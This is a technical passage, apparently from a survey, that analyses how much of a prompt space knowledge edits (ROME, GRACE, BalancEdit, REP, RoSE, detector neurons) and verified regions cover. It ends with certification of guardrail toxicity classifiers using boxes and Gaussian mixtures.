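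Coverage depends as much on the list of prompts as on the region, so a coverage figure means little without a description of the prompts. If the region is just the key vector at the end of "The Eiffel Tower", coverage is 100% when every prompt on the list opens with those words, and almost certainly zero when every prompt opens with "My aunt says the Eiffel Tower".

Most papers on editing report the share of reworded prompts to which the edited model gives the new answer, rather than coverage. This success rate can be lower than coverage, because a prompt may lie inside the region and still get a wrong answer. It can also be higher. ROME changes the output for nearly every key vector, so its edits often work on prompts far outside any region to which a guarantee applies. GRACE replaces a layer's output only inside balls around stored keys, so an answer can't change unless the prompt's activation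 lies in a ball. For a single GRACE edit, coverage of previously wrong rewordings is therefore at least the share of them that the edit corrects.

### GRACE's held-out questions

The 2022 paper that introduced GRACE includes an early measurement of coverage. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a 60-million-parameter T5 model trained to answer questions. They took several rewordings of each question and split them at random into an edit group and a held-out group. They then fed the model 1,000 inputs from the edit group, correcting its errors as they went. After each edit, they ran the whole held-out group through the model and recorded which ball, if any, each question landed in.

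With an initial radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-out rewordings eventually landed in a ball, by which time the codebook had 547 entries. The other 40% fell outside every ball, so the model behaved as if it had not been edited.

The 60% figure probably overstates the coverage of a single ball, because the stream of edits could contain several rewordings of the same question, each with its own ball, and a held-out question counted as covered if it landed in any of them. However, the held-out questions that did land in a ball were mostly answered correctly.

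Hartvigsen and colleagues repeated the test with larger initial radii. More held-out questions then fell inside each key's ball, and the codebook was smaller. But too many fell inside the largest balls, and the researchers link this to the model's loss of accuracy on its original test questions. In a longer run of 3,000 edits, accuracy on held-out rewordings also rose with the initial radius, and results stopped changing once it passed 6.0.

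The choice of layer mattered too. In the longer run, edits in T5's second and fourth blocks generalised well at initial radii of both 0.1 and 3.0, but edits in the sixth block didn't generalise when the radius was small. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that some layers place questions with the same meaning closer together than others. If so, the same radius can give high coverage at one layer and almost none at another.

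The examples of successful keys show what kind of rewording a ball captures. One key covers "What type of voice is Gemma Bosini?", "What kind of voice is Gemma Bosini?" and "What is the voice of Gemma Bosini?", which share the name and most of their other words. Another key gives the answer George McRae, an architect, to several questions about who designed the Queen Victoria Building. It also covers "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", which asks something different. The test set lists this question as a rewording, so the key covers at least one prompt that arguably shouldn't count as intended.

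### Rewordings in a medical benchmark

In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (July 2026), Zhu, Wu and Shen ran a newer test of GRACE on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They corrected wrong answers about medical scans, then asked the same question about the same scan in four other ways, including a paraphrase, a version with synonyms or abbreviations, and one in the clipped style of clinical notes.

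After a single edit, GRACE corrected 17% to 47% of the reworded questions that four medical models had answered wrongly, depending on the model. After 200 consecutive edits, it corrected 15% to 39%. These are success rates, and two details suggest that coverage could be much higher.

GRACE often failed even on the questions it had edited. Single edits corrected only 57% to 73% of these questions, although each question's activation is the stored key and so lies at the centre of the ball. Zhu and colleagues had the models generate their answers without giving them the correct preceding words, which makes success harder.

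The second is the size of the balls. Zhu and colleagues measured closeness by cosine distance and used an initial radius of 1.0. If cosine distance has its usual meaning, one minus the cosine similarity, such a ball contains every activation at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the key. In the medical models whose internal vectors they examined, all 1.5 million sampled pairs had positive cosine similarity. If the same holds at the edited layer, a single ball would contain practically every prompt. GRACE's poor results on rewordings would then come from stored values that don't work for other wordings, and a larger region wouldn't help.

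Zhu and colleagues did measure directly how often prompts fall inside the balls of a related method, BalancEdit. It sets each radius with two reference inputs. One is a rewording of the edited question with the same image, and the other is the original question with a black image. If their distances from the key are $d_+$ and $d_-$, the radius is

$$(1-\alpha)\,d_+ + \alpha\, d_-$$

so a larger $\alpha$ usually gives a larger ball. The table shows the share of test inputs that fell inside some ball. The new images show the same medical finding as the edited one, so an edit should ideally apply to them as well.

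| $\alpha$ | Reworded question, LLaVA-Med | Reworded question, BioMed-Qwen | New image, LLaVA-Med | New image, BioMed-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 24% | 68% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Even at the smallest setting, $\alpha = 0.01$, the balls contain nearly every rewording. This is expected, because the formula sets the radius to roughly the distance of a rewording. But the balls contain almost none of the new images, so an editor who tested only rewordings would wrongly conclude that this setting covers nearly all intended inputs. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the balls contain 24% of new images for one model and 68% for the other, so a radius tuned on one model can't simply be reused on another.

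Edits also failed on some prompts inside the region. BioMed-Qwen scored 0.76 on reworded questions at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.20$, although nearly all of them were inside a ball at both settings. BalancEdit merged more edits under shared keys when the balls were larger. At $\alpha = 0.20$ it formed only 2% of the possible keys, so edits with quite different answers had to share a key.

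### How similar a key has to be

In ROME and related methods, whether a prompt receives the edit depends on its key's whitened similarity to the edited key, not on whether the key lies in a ball. Yan and colleagues derive how large this similarity must be. For a key $k$ and the edited key $k_*$, the similarity is $\beta(k) = k^\top C^{-1} k_*$, and $k$ receives the fraction $s(k) = \beta(k)/\beta(k_*)$ of the intended change.

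They simplify the downstream network to a single attention layer with value matrix $W_V$, followed by the matrix that scores each word. Suppose that the old answer leads the new one by $\epsilon_1$ before the edit, and that we want the new answer to lead by $\epsilon_2$ afterwards. Let $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ be the score vectors of the two answers. If a key retrieves $\beta(k)\,v_*$, the edit succeeds only if

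$$\beta(k)\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^\top W_V v_* > \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

The left side is largest when $v_*$ points in the best possible direction, which gives a lower bound for every key that represents the edited fact:

$$\beta(k) \ge \beta_{\min} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^\top W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

For unrelated keys, let $\epsilon_3$ be the lead of the correct answer over the edit's new answer. The similarity then has an upper bound:

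$$|\beta(k)| \le \beta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \|w - w_{\text{new}}\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

Yan and colleagues present both bounds as conditions that a good edit must satisfy, but only the upper bound can support a guarantee. A key below $\beta_{\min}$ can't produce the new answer with the required lead in the simplified model. A key above it may still fail, because $v_*$ may not point in the best direction and attention may pass on only part of the value. So the lower bound can rule prompts out of a region but can't prove that the edit works on the prompts that remain. Any unrelated key within the upper bound keeps its correct answer ahead of the new one, though some keys beyond that bound would be safe too.

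Making $v_*$ longer lowers $\beta_{\min}$, so the edit reaches less similar keys, but it lowers $\beta_{\max}$ by the same factor. The two bounds therefore still conflict. The ratio $\beta_{\min}/\beta_{\max}$ doesn't depend on $v_*$ and is at least $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)/\epsilon_3$. If all three leads are equal, intended keys must be at least twice as similar to the edited key as unrelated keys are allowed to be.

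### Renamed subjects and long contexts

Yan and colleagues tested whether real keys meet these bounds, using 100 facts from CounterFact and the keys in layer 5 of LLaMA-2. They first tested ten rephrasings of each subject's name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". In a second test they shuffled the tokens of each name, and in a third they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompt. They divided each similarity by the subject's similarity to itself, which in effect gives the factor $s(k)$.

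Rephrased and shuffled names generally had similarities below 0.4, and some were no higher than those of random keys. Prompts that kept the name but had a long text before it had similarities from 0.2 to 0.9. A region that required at least 80% of the intended change, $s(k) \ge 0.8$, would therefore exclude most of the rephrased and shuffled names and some of the prompts with long contexts.

Yet many of these edits worked. On a separate set of 400 facts, ROME produced the new answer for about 61% of prompts with rephrased names and 90% of those with long contexts, but only 13% of those with shuffled names. Many rephrased prompts apparently gave the new answer despite receiving less than half of the intended change. One likely reason is that ROME makes a larger change than necessary, so a fraction of it can be enough. Yan and colleagues found that value vectors were much longer after an edit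 than before.

Lowering the guarantee's threshold would cover more of these prompts, but lowering it far would also admit unrelated keys. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to CounterFact subjects, excluding texts that contained the subject's tokens. For many subjects, they found unrelated keys with whitened similarities above 2,500. The closest match for Michael Jordan, at 3,899, was a text ending in "Kobe", another basketball player. For the BMW Z3, it was a text ending in "The Toyota Celica", at 3,570. For the American football player Emmitt Smith, it was a list of baseball pitchers, at 8,470.

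These scores are not divided by the subject's own similarity, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.4 for renamed subjects. Dividing them by 11,008, the number of entries in a LLaMA-2 key, gives a rough conversion, because an ordinary key's similarity to itself should average its number of entries, as with the 6,400 entries of GPT-2 XL's keys. On that scale, the Kobe text would receive about 35% of an edit to Michael Jordan, and the list of pitchers about 77% of an edit to Emmitt Smith. The subjects' own similarities may differ from the average. But if the conversion is roughly right, some unrelated texts are as close to the edited key as most renamed subjects are, and no threshold on whitened similarity can include most renamed subjects while excluding those texts.

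### Learning keys that stay together

Yan and colleagues' remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), moves the keys instead of the threshold. It places a small network, the adapter, just before the edited matrix, and replaces each key $k$ by

$$\hat k = g(k)\,f(k) + k$$

The function $f$ computes a correction, which is applied at test time only if the value of the gate $g$ passes a threshold of 0.9. REP trains an adapter to give keys from rephrased names in several contexts high whitened similarity with $k_*$. It first scales these keys to length 1, because otherwise the adapter learns to raise the similarity just by making them longer. A second term in the loss keeps $k_*$ in place.

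For each fact, half of the altered prompts went into training and half were kept for testing. The table shows how often the edited LLaMA-2 gave the new answer.

| Prompts | ROME | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased names used in training | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| New rephrased names | 62.6% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled names used in training | 13.0% | 59.9% |
| New shuffled names | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| Long contexts used in training | 89.8% | 91.7% |
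| New long contexts | 89.8% | 91.3% |

The gain on new rephrased names, 13 points, is about half the gain on names used to train the adapter. Similarly, measuring a region's coverage on the wordings that shaped it would give too high a figure. The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points comes from the most favourable case, which used the EMMET editing method and shuffled names from training. Few users would type the tokens of a name in the wrong order, so the figures for new rephrased names are a better guide to practice.

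How much REP harms related facts depends on the model. In LLaMA-2, the share of related facts that an edit left intact fell by at most 1.6 points. In Qwen2-7B, it fell from 95.6% to 91.0% with ROME and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET. The adapter had pulled in keys that should have stayed outside the region.

REP also makes the region harder to describe. The set of adjusted keys $\hat k$ that receive at least 80% of the change is still a half-space, and the worst-case formulas for balls and boxes of adjusted keys still apply. The region of original keys consists of every $k$ that the adapter maps into that half-space. Its boundary depends on two small trained networks and jumps wherever the gate switches on. To prove something about a ball of original keys, one must first bound the adapter's outputs over that ball.

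### Deviation and tolerance

Liu and colleagues approach the same problem from the output side of the edited matrix. They edit several facts about one subject and then ask about them in a different form. The edit might use the statement "The CEO of Apple is", while the test asks "Who is the CEO of Apple?" after an instruction to answer briefly. Let $k_o$ be the key from the original statement and $\tilde k$ the key from the new form. The activation deviation is the difference between what the edit adds in the two cases:

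$$D = \|\Delta W \tilde k - \Delta W k_o\|$$

Liu and colleagues compare $D$ with the tolerance radius $R_{\text{tol}}$ ($R$ in their paper), the limit on random noise in the value vector described earlier. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average deviation was 26.1, which exceeds the average tolerance of 23.3 for joint edits. The average tolerance for facts edited alone was 92.9. When they replaced the covariance matrix $C$ in the update with the identity matrix, the deviation fell to 17.4. They call the effect of $C$ a covariance trap, because the inverse of $C$ enlarges differences in directions where ordinary keys vary little.

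A short calculation connects $D$ to whitened similarity. Suppose that the joint edits share one key $k_o$, and write $r = v_* - Wk_o$ for the intended change and $q = k_o^\top C^{-1}k_o$. The update is then $\Delta W = r\,k_o^\top C^{-1}/(1+q)$, and with $s(\tilde k)$ measured relative to $k_o$,

$$D = \frac{q}{1+q}\,\|r\|\,\big|1 - s(\tilde k)\big|$$

So $D$ is the size of the edit multiplied by the fraction by which a new wording falls short of it or overshoots it. It depends on the factor $s$ that Yan and colleagues measured. The keys with $D \le R_{\text{tol}}$ form a slab around the plane $s(k) = 1$, and coverage in Liu and colleagues' setting would be the share of new wordings whose keys lie in that slab. The two averages alone don't determine this share.

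The paper's theoretical argument for the trap also conflicts with the formula. To show that $C^{-1}$ enlarges the deviation, Liu and colleagues assume that $k_o^\top C^{-1}(\tilde k - k_o)$ is close to zero. But $D$ is proportional to that quantity, so the assumption would make the deviation vanish. The evidence for the trap is therefore the measured drop from 26.1 to 17.4. That comparison is confounded, because replacing $C$ also changes $q$, and therefore how much of the edit the original wording receives.

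The tolerance radius comes from only ten trials at each noise size, so it is not a worst-case certificate. The trials also used noise in random directions, whereas the deviation lies along $r$, the direction of the edit, by the calculation above. Qwen2.5-7B's value vectors have 3,584 entries, so random noise typically has only about 1/60 of its length along $r$. Noise of length 23.3 would typically shift the value by only about 0.4 in that direction, so the trials give little evidence about the effect of a shift of 26.1.

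The results fit this doubt. MEMIT-Merge, the method Liu and colleagues diagnose, still gave the new answer to 75.5% of the instructed questions in Qwen, even though the average deviation exceeded the average tolerance. Yet they call the failure a deterministic consequence of $D$ exceeding $R_{\text{tol}}$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the identity matrix reduced the deviation from 2.6 to 2.2, which was still too large by their criterion because the joint tolerance was 1.7.

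Their full remedy, Robust Same-subject Editing (RoSE), is therefore also meant to widen the tolerance. It uses the identity matrix and searches for the value vector using gradients averaged over eight phrasings of each relation. The table gives success rates on instructed questions.

| Model and test | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, edited facts | 75.5% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5, paraphrases | 52.8% | 63.8% |
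| Qwen2.5, unrelated facts | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1, edited facts | 75.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1, paraphrases | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1, unrelated facts | 65.2% | 64.8% |

Removing $C$ did little harm to unrelated facts in these tests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the low cosine similarity between keys of different subjects, which averaged 0.04 in one comparison. This explanation does not hold for closely related subjects. The keys of "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and an edit that changed who released the iPhone 16 to Elon Musk also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps $C$.

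### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues found that a fact's keys change little when the question changes form, whereas Yan and colleagues found that keys for the same subject differ widely between prompts. The two teams changed different parts of the prompt and measured similarity differently.

| Change to the prompt | Raw cosine similarity | Whitened similarity |
|---|---|---|
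| Name kept, other words changed | 0.88 to 0.92 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.2 to 0.9 (Yan and colleagues, long contexts) |
| Subject renamed | Neither paper reports it | Generally below 0.4 (Yan and colleagues) |

When a prompt keeps the name, only the words before it can change the key. A new name usually ends in a different token, so the whole computation starts from a different token. Liu and colleagues mostly kept the name in their rewritten questions, but one question changes "Apple" to "Apple Inc.", so the name ends in a different token.

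The choice of similarity measure also matters, because raw cosine similarity is dominated by the directions in which all keys are large. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for ROME, a key with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the edited key received only 72.5% of the change. A key with a raw cosine similarity of 0.9 can therefore have almost any whitened similarity, and only the whitened similarity determines how much of a ROME edit a prompt receives.

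Yan and colleagues' long-context prompts come closest to separating the two explanations, renaming and whitening. These prompts kept the name, as Liu and colleagues' mostly did, and whitened similarity still fell as low as 0.2, so renaming can't explain the whole difference. How much whitening contributes is still unclear, because adding 512 tokens of unrelated text disturbs a prompt more than turning a statement into a question does, and the papers used different models. Computing similarity with and without whitening on the same prompts would settle this.

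## Unrelated prompts inside the region, and points no prompt produces

Making a region larger brings in more rewordings of the edited prompt, but it also brings in prompts that have nothing to do with the edit. Intrusion is the share of unrelated prompts whose activation lies inside the region:

$$\mathrm{intr}(R) = \Pr_{p \sim U}\big[E(p) \in R\big]$$

Here $U$ is a probability distribution over unrelated prompts, in practice a list of them. The choice of list matters as much as it does for coverage. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the list could hold random Wikipedia sentences, hardly any of which mention a tower, or questions about the Louvre and the Tokyo Tower. The same region might contain none of the Wikipedia sentences but half of the landmark questions.

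An unrelated prompt is a problem when its activation lies in $R_{\text{change}}$, the region where the edit has to change the answer. If the activation of a prompt about the Louvre's location lies there, proving that the model prefers Rome to Paris throughout the region also proves that it answers that prompt incorrectly.

### The chance that a random prompt triggers an edit

The detector neuron of Sutton and colleagues responds only inside a small cap on the sphere of normalised activations, and they prove an upper limit on how many random prompts land in that cap. The limit depends on how widely activations spread out. To measure this, they draw two activations $x$ and $y$ independently from a distribution $D$ and define the intrinsic dimension

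$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\big)$$

The constants make $n(D, 0)$ equal to $d$ when the points fill a $d$-dimensional unit ball evenly. On a sphere of radius 1, $\langle x-y, y\rangle$ equals $\langle x, y\rangle - 1$, so the probability in the formula is the chance that two random prompts have activations within a certain angle of each other. The higher this probability, the lower $n$ is. If all prompts had the same activation, the probability would be 1 for any negative $\delta$ and $n$ would be −1.

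For a detector with threshold $t$ centred on the edited prompt's activation, the theorem states that

$$P(\text{a prompt from } D \text{ activates the detector}) \le 2^{-(1+n)/2}, \qquad n = n\big(D,\, 2t(t-2)\big)$$

To prove the theorem, let $P$ be the probability that one random prompt lands in the cap. Two independent prompts both land there with probability $P^2$. Two points in the same cap can't be farther apart than the cap is wide, so $P^2$ is at most the probability that two random activations are that close, which is $2^{-(1+n)}$ by the definition of $n$. Taking the square root gives the theorem. With the usual threshold of 0.005, two activations are close enough if they are at most 11.5 degrees apart, which is twice the cap's angular radius.

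With an intrinsic dimension of 10, the chance that a random prompt wrongly triggers the edit is at most $2^{-5.5}$, or about 2.2%. That is up to about 22,000 prompts in a million. With a dimension of 20, the limit falls to $2^{-10.5}$, or about 0.07%, which is up to about 700 prompts in a million.

The square root can make the limit much higher than the share of prompts a cap actually catches. Suppose activations fell evenly into 10,000 tight, well-separated clusters. A cap over one cluster would catch 0.01% of prompts. Two random prompts would share a cluster with probability 1/10,000, so the theorem would guarantee only that the cap catches at most 1%. The limit is this loose because it must hold whichever prompt the editor corrects, including one whose cap covers an unusually dense cluster.

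Nobody knows the true $n$ for a language model either. Sutton and colleagues estimate it from samples such as 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, so the percentages they derive are estimates too, although the theorem is exact.

### False positives by layer

Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 edits, one at a time, from each of two sets of factual prompts, at various depths in Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and Mamba-1.4B. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts from the same set activated the detectors. The theorem guarantees much less in the early layers because intrinsic dimension is low there. Intrinsic dimension peaks about halfway through the models, where the team also found that edits work best.

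They also tested detectors for 1,000 edits on Pile-10k, a collection of varied text. No prompt activated a detector at layer 21 of Llama (9,710 prompts) or layer 18 of GPT-J (8,640 prompts), and the average activation rate at layer 33 of Mamba was 0.016%.

In a harder test, 10,000 edits shared one jet-pack block, the extra block that holds one detector per edit. The edits came from Multi-CounterFact, a set of short factual statements, and the test prompts included the remaining 10,877 statements. A test prompt counted as a false positive if it activated any detector in the block.

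| Model and layer | False positives, Wikipedia | False positives, other statements | Guaranteed limit per edit, Wikipedia | Guaranteed limit per edit, other statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 17 | 0% | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 0% | 0.02% | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| Mamba-1.4B, layer 33 | 0% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.48% |

The measured rates are tiny, and in Llama only about nine of the leftover statements activated any detector. The theorem doesn't guarantee rates this low for a whole block, because it limits the false positives of a single detector. For a block we have to add up the limits, and 10,000 times 0.18% is far more than 100%. To keep the guaranteed total for Llama below 1% on these statements, an editor would have to stop at five edits. A measured rate of zero on some 19,500 Wikipedia prompts isn't a guarantee either, since a true rate of 0.015% would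 produce no false positives in a sample of that size about one time in twenty.

Mamba's limit is nearly ten times higher for factual statements than for Wikipedia text. The statements resemble one another, so their activations lie closer together and $n$ is smaller. A distribution containing only close variants of the edited prompt could have an $n$ near −1, which would put the limit near 100%. The theorem gives no information about any particular prompt, so it allows an edit to trigger on every question about the Tokyo Tower, as long as such questions are rare in $D$.

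The low rates also go with a narrow aim. Sutton and colleagues want each edit to change the output for only one prompt, so they count rewordings of that prompt as false positives and don't test whether the correction carries over to them. Widening the caps quickly weakens the guarantee. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.05 increases the cap's radius from 0.10 to 0.32, and the guaranteed limit on their factual prompts then reaches 10% or more in most layers of most models.

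Recentring the activations by subtracting their average, as the jet-pack block does, helps a little. In layer 18 of GPT-J, it gives an intrinsic dimension of 16.7, compared with 13.9 in the space that GRACE uses, which is not recentred. By the theorem's formula, the higher dimension lowers the limit from about 0.57% to 0.22%, but in practice the two methods had similar false-positive rates.

### Overlapping keys in ROME

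ROME has no cap, so its intrusion depends on how strong an effect we are willing to ignore. The definition of $C$ gives a limit much like the theorem above. As derived earlier, the squared strength $s(k)^2$ averages $1/q$ over ordinary keys, where $q = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. The share of ordinary keys with a strength of at least $a$ in either direction can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{q\,a^2}$$

because otherwise those keys alone would push the average above $1/q$. For a typical edit to GPT-2 XL, $q$ is about 6,400. At most 0.024% of ordinary keys can then receive 80% or more of the change, and at most 6.25% can receive 5% or more.

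ROME acts at every token, so even a small limit can allow many such keys in a large body of text. For a LLaMA-2 key, which has 11,008 entries rather than 6,400, the limit for a strength of 0.8 is 0.014%. That would allow about 11,000 such keys in the 80 million tokens that Yan and colleagues searched, so the colliding texts they found don't contradict the limit.

Hu and colleagues also found heavy-tailed overlaps in the angles between whitened keys. In the last layer of Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, the whitened keys of different subjects mostly lie near 90 degrees apart. They did not see this pattern in the raw keys, though Liu and colleagues found raw keys of different subjects nearly at right angles in one comparison.

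They also report that overlap weakens as models grow. Their evidence is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the strengths divided by the square of their average second power (for strengths that average zero). It tends to rise with size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. But kurtosis is a poor guide to the worst case. If a fraction $f$ of subject pairs overlap with strength $a$ and the rest don't overlap at all, it equals

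$$\frac{f a^4}{(f a^2)^2} = \frac{1}{f}$$

and $a$ has dropped out. Higher kurtosis can mean that fewer pairs overlap, but not that those pairs overlap less. The near-total overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky in the first layer, for example, is no weaker in GPT-J than in three smaller GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was also lower in later layers, which Hu and colleagues read as more overlap there. ROME edits middle layers, so results from the first layer may be too optimistic about ordinary pairs.

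Small overlaps can add up. After $N$ edits, the output for an unrelated key has moved by the sum of $N$ changes, each multiplied by its own strength. If the strengths are about 1/80, as in GPT-2 XL, and the changes are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, the sum grows like $\sqrt N/80$. After 100 edits, an ordinary key would receive about an eighth of a full edit. Hu and colleagues attribute the severe damage that ROME and MEMIT do to a model after dozens or hundreds of consecutive edits to overlap. Sutton and colleagues measured the effect of a single edit on perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, using the original model's continuations of other prompts. One ROME edit raised perplexity by 3.6% in Llama-3-8B and 6.8% in GPT-J, while a detector neuron raised it by less than 0.1% in both.

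### Sentences with the wrong meaning

Prompts that resemble the intended ones but mean something else are harder to keep out of a region than random Wikipedia sentences. *NLP Verification* concerns a classifier that must recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase one such question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask about being a machine. If the vector of this new sentence falls inside a region around the original, a proof that the classifier gives one label throughout the region guarantees that it mislabels the new sentence. The researchers call this an embedding error.

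The embedding gap includes a second problem besides embedding errors. According to *NLP Verification*, usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences.

To build a region, the researchers start from one sentence and generate variants with typos, changed or missing words, or new phrasing from a language model. A second network, such as Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a vector. They rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which the vectors vary most, then draw the smallest box that contains them all. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the vectors, would fit more closely, but the computation required to find it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

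The variants can change the meaning. One rule inserts a negation, which does little harm to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". The researchers left this rule out for a set of medical questions because it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

If a box contains sentences with the wrong label, they shrink it. For each unwanted sentence, they move one face of the box just past it, choosing the face that cuts off the fewest wanted sentences. They note that rewordings of the unwanted sentence may remain inside. If the classifier labels those rewordings correctly, no verifier can prove that the whole box has the wanted sentences' label, so a correct classifier fails the check because the region is badly drawn.

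*NLP Verification* uses two measures of success. Verifiability is the share of regions that a prover can verify, and generalisability is the share of a target set of sentence vectors that falls inside at least one region. Fixed-size balls or cubes around single sentences force a trade-off between the two, because small regions are easy to verify but contain few new sentences. A prover could even verify every region without any of them containing a sentence outside the original data. Boxes drawn around variants did better on both measures, partly because their size suited the task better and partly because of their shape.

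The target set for generalisability also consists of machine-made variants, which are assumed to keep the original meaning. Vicuna's sentence about enjoying conversation does not. If that sentence were in both the region and the target set, it would raise the measured coverage when it should count as intrusion, so the accuracy of the coverage figure depends on the quality of the rephrasings.

### Boxes and Gaussian mixtures around toxic prompts

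Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, measured both problems for guardrail classifiers, which are models that screen the text going into or out of a chatbot. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful text. Each classifier turns an exchange between a user and a chatbot into one final activation $x$ and computes a score $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is here the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange is classified as harmful. No weights are edited, but as with a repair, the question is whether every activation in a region gets the right answer.

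The region was a box, with rotated axes, around the activations of 9,900 toxic exchanges from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset. Kezins and colleagues tested it on another 100 toxic exchanges and 100 harmless ones. Recall, or coverage, is the share of toxic test activations inside the box. They define precision as the share of harmless activations outside it, so intrusion is 100% minus precision.

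| Region | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | GPT-2 | 83% | 56% |
| One box | Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 89% |
| Several boxes | GPT-2 | about 61% | about 65% |
| Several boxes | Llama-3.1-8B | up to 28% | about 64% |

By their definition, GPT-2's single box contains 44% of the harmless exchanges, so proving that the classifier flags everything in the box would also prove that it wrongly flags those exchanges. Precision more often means the share of captured items that are truly toxic. If the figures follow that convention, intrusion is about 65% for GPT-2 and 3% for Llama. Splitting the toxic exchanges into clusters, with a box around each, barely improved Llama's recall and made its precision much worse.

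Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low recall to toxic activations spread over a vast area. The number of dimensions may explain much of it. Along any fixed axis, a new toxic exchange has a 2/9,901 chance, or about 0.02%, of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. It is inside the box only if it falls within the range on every axis. If the axes were independent, this would happen 86% of the time in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 44% of the time in Llama's 4,096. GPT-2's measured 83% is close to that. Llama's 23% is lower, perhaps because the axes were themselves chosen to fit the construction exchanges, a fit that is less reliable in more dimensions.

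For the final check, they rebuilt the boxes from 10,000 toxic exchanges and used the entry-by-entry formula given earlier to calculate the lowest score in each configuration. For all three classifiers, every configuration had a counterexample, meaning an activation inside a box that scored below the threshold.

These counterexamples are weak evidence about the classifiers, because a check over a whole box is very hard to pass. The lowest score occurs at the corner where every entry takes its least favourable value at once. Suppose the entries vary independently, roughly follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the score. The extremes of 10,000 exchanges then lie about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean on each axis. In 768 dimensions, the corner's score before the sigmoid is $3.85\sqrt{768}$, or about 107, standard deviations below average. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 246. Real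 entries don't contribute equally, which makes the corner less extreme. Even so, a classifier could catch every toxic text anyone writes and still fail this check.

Kezins and colleagues offer better evidence that the holes are real. They ran the classifiers on the construction exchanges themselves, and some scored very low. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against main thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. In one example, a user's list of insults about women is followed by an unrelated reply about news articles. A box drawn around all the construction exchanges includes the ones the classifier missed, so the single boxes were certain to fail regardless of the scores at their corners. These are real errors, but an ordinary test finds them. The argument is less direct with several boxes, because the clustering method can leave isolated exchanges out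 of every cluster.

Their second kind of region avoids the corners. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the toxic activations. Since $z = w \cdot x + b$ is linear in $x$, a component with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ gives scores that also follow a bell curve, with mean $w\cdot\mu + b$ and variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. The probability that a random draw scores above a threshold $\tau$ is then

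$$P = \sum_c \pi_c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - (w\cdot\mu_c + b)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_c w}}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_c$ is the weight of component $c$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. There is no approximation in this calculation, but the probability refers to draws from the fitted mixture, which may not match real text. The classifiers' results on 100 toxic test exchanges allow a rough comparison.

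| Classifier | Draws from the mixture above the threshold | Toxic test exchanges above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |

Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test exchanges, which makes the results in the right-hand column look better than they should. Even so, gaps of 20 and 31 points are hard to explain by chance or by that choice alone, so the spread of scores in the mixtures probably differs from the spread of real scores. For Llama, the mixtures had to leave out correlations between entries, because estimating all of them takes far more than 10,000 activations.

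BERT's 55% is also very sensitive to the threshold, rising to 100% when the threshold is lowered to 0.13. Before the sigmoid, the two thresholds are −0.08 and −1.90, and nearly half of the modelled scores lie between them.

### Points that no text produces

Kezins and colleagues could not say which text, if any, corresponds to the corner of a box, and they call turning such a point back into text fundamentally impossible. Most points in a box correspond to no text, because a model can produce only finitely many activations and a finite set of points has zero volume. The Gaussian mixtures have the same problem, since they assign zero probability to the set of all activations that texts can produce. If a mixture certificate gives a figure of 90%, that is a percentage of random draws from the mixture, and no text produces those draws.

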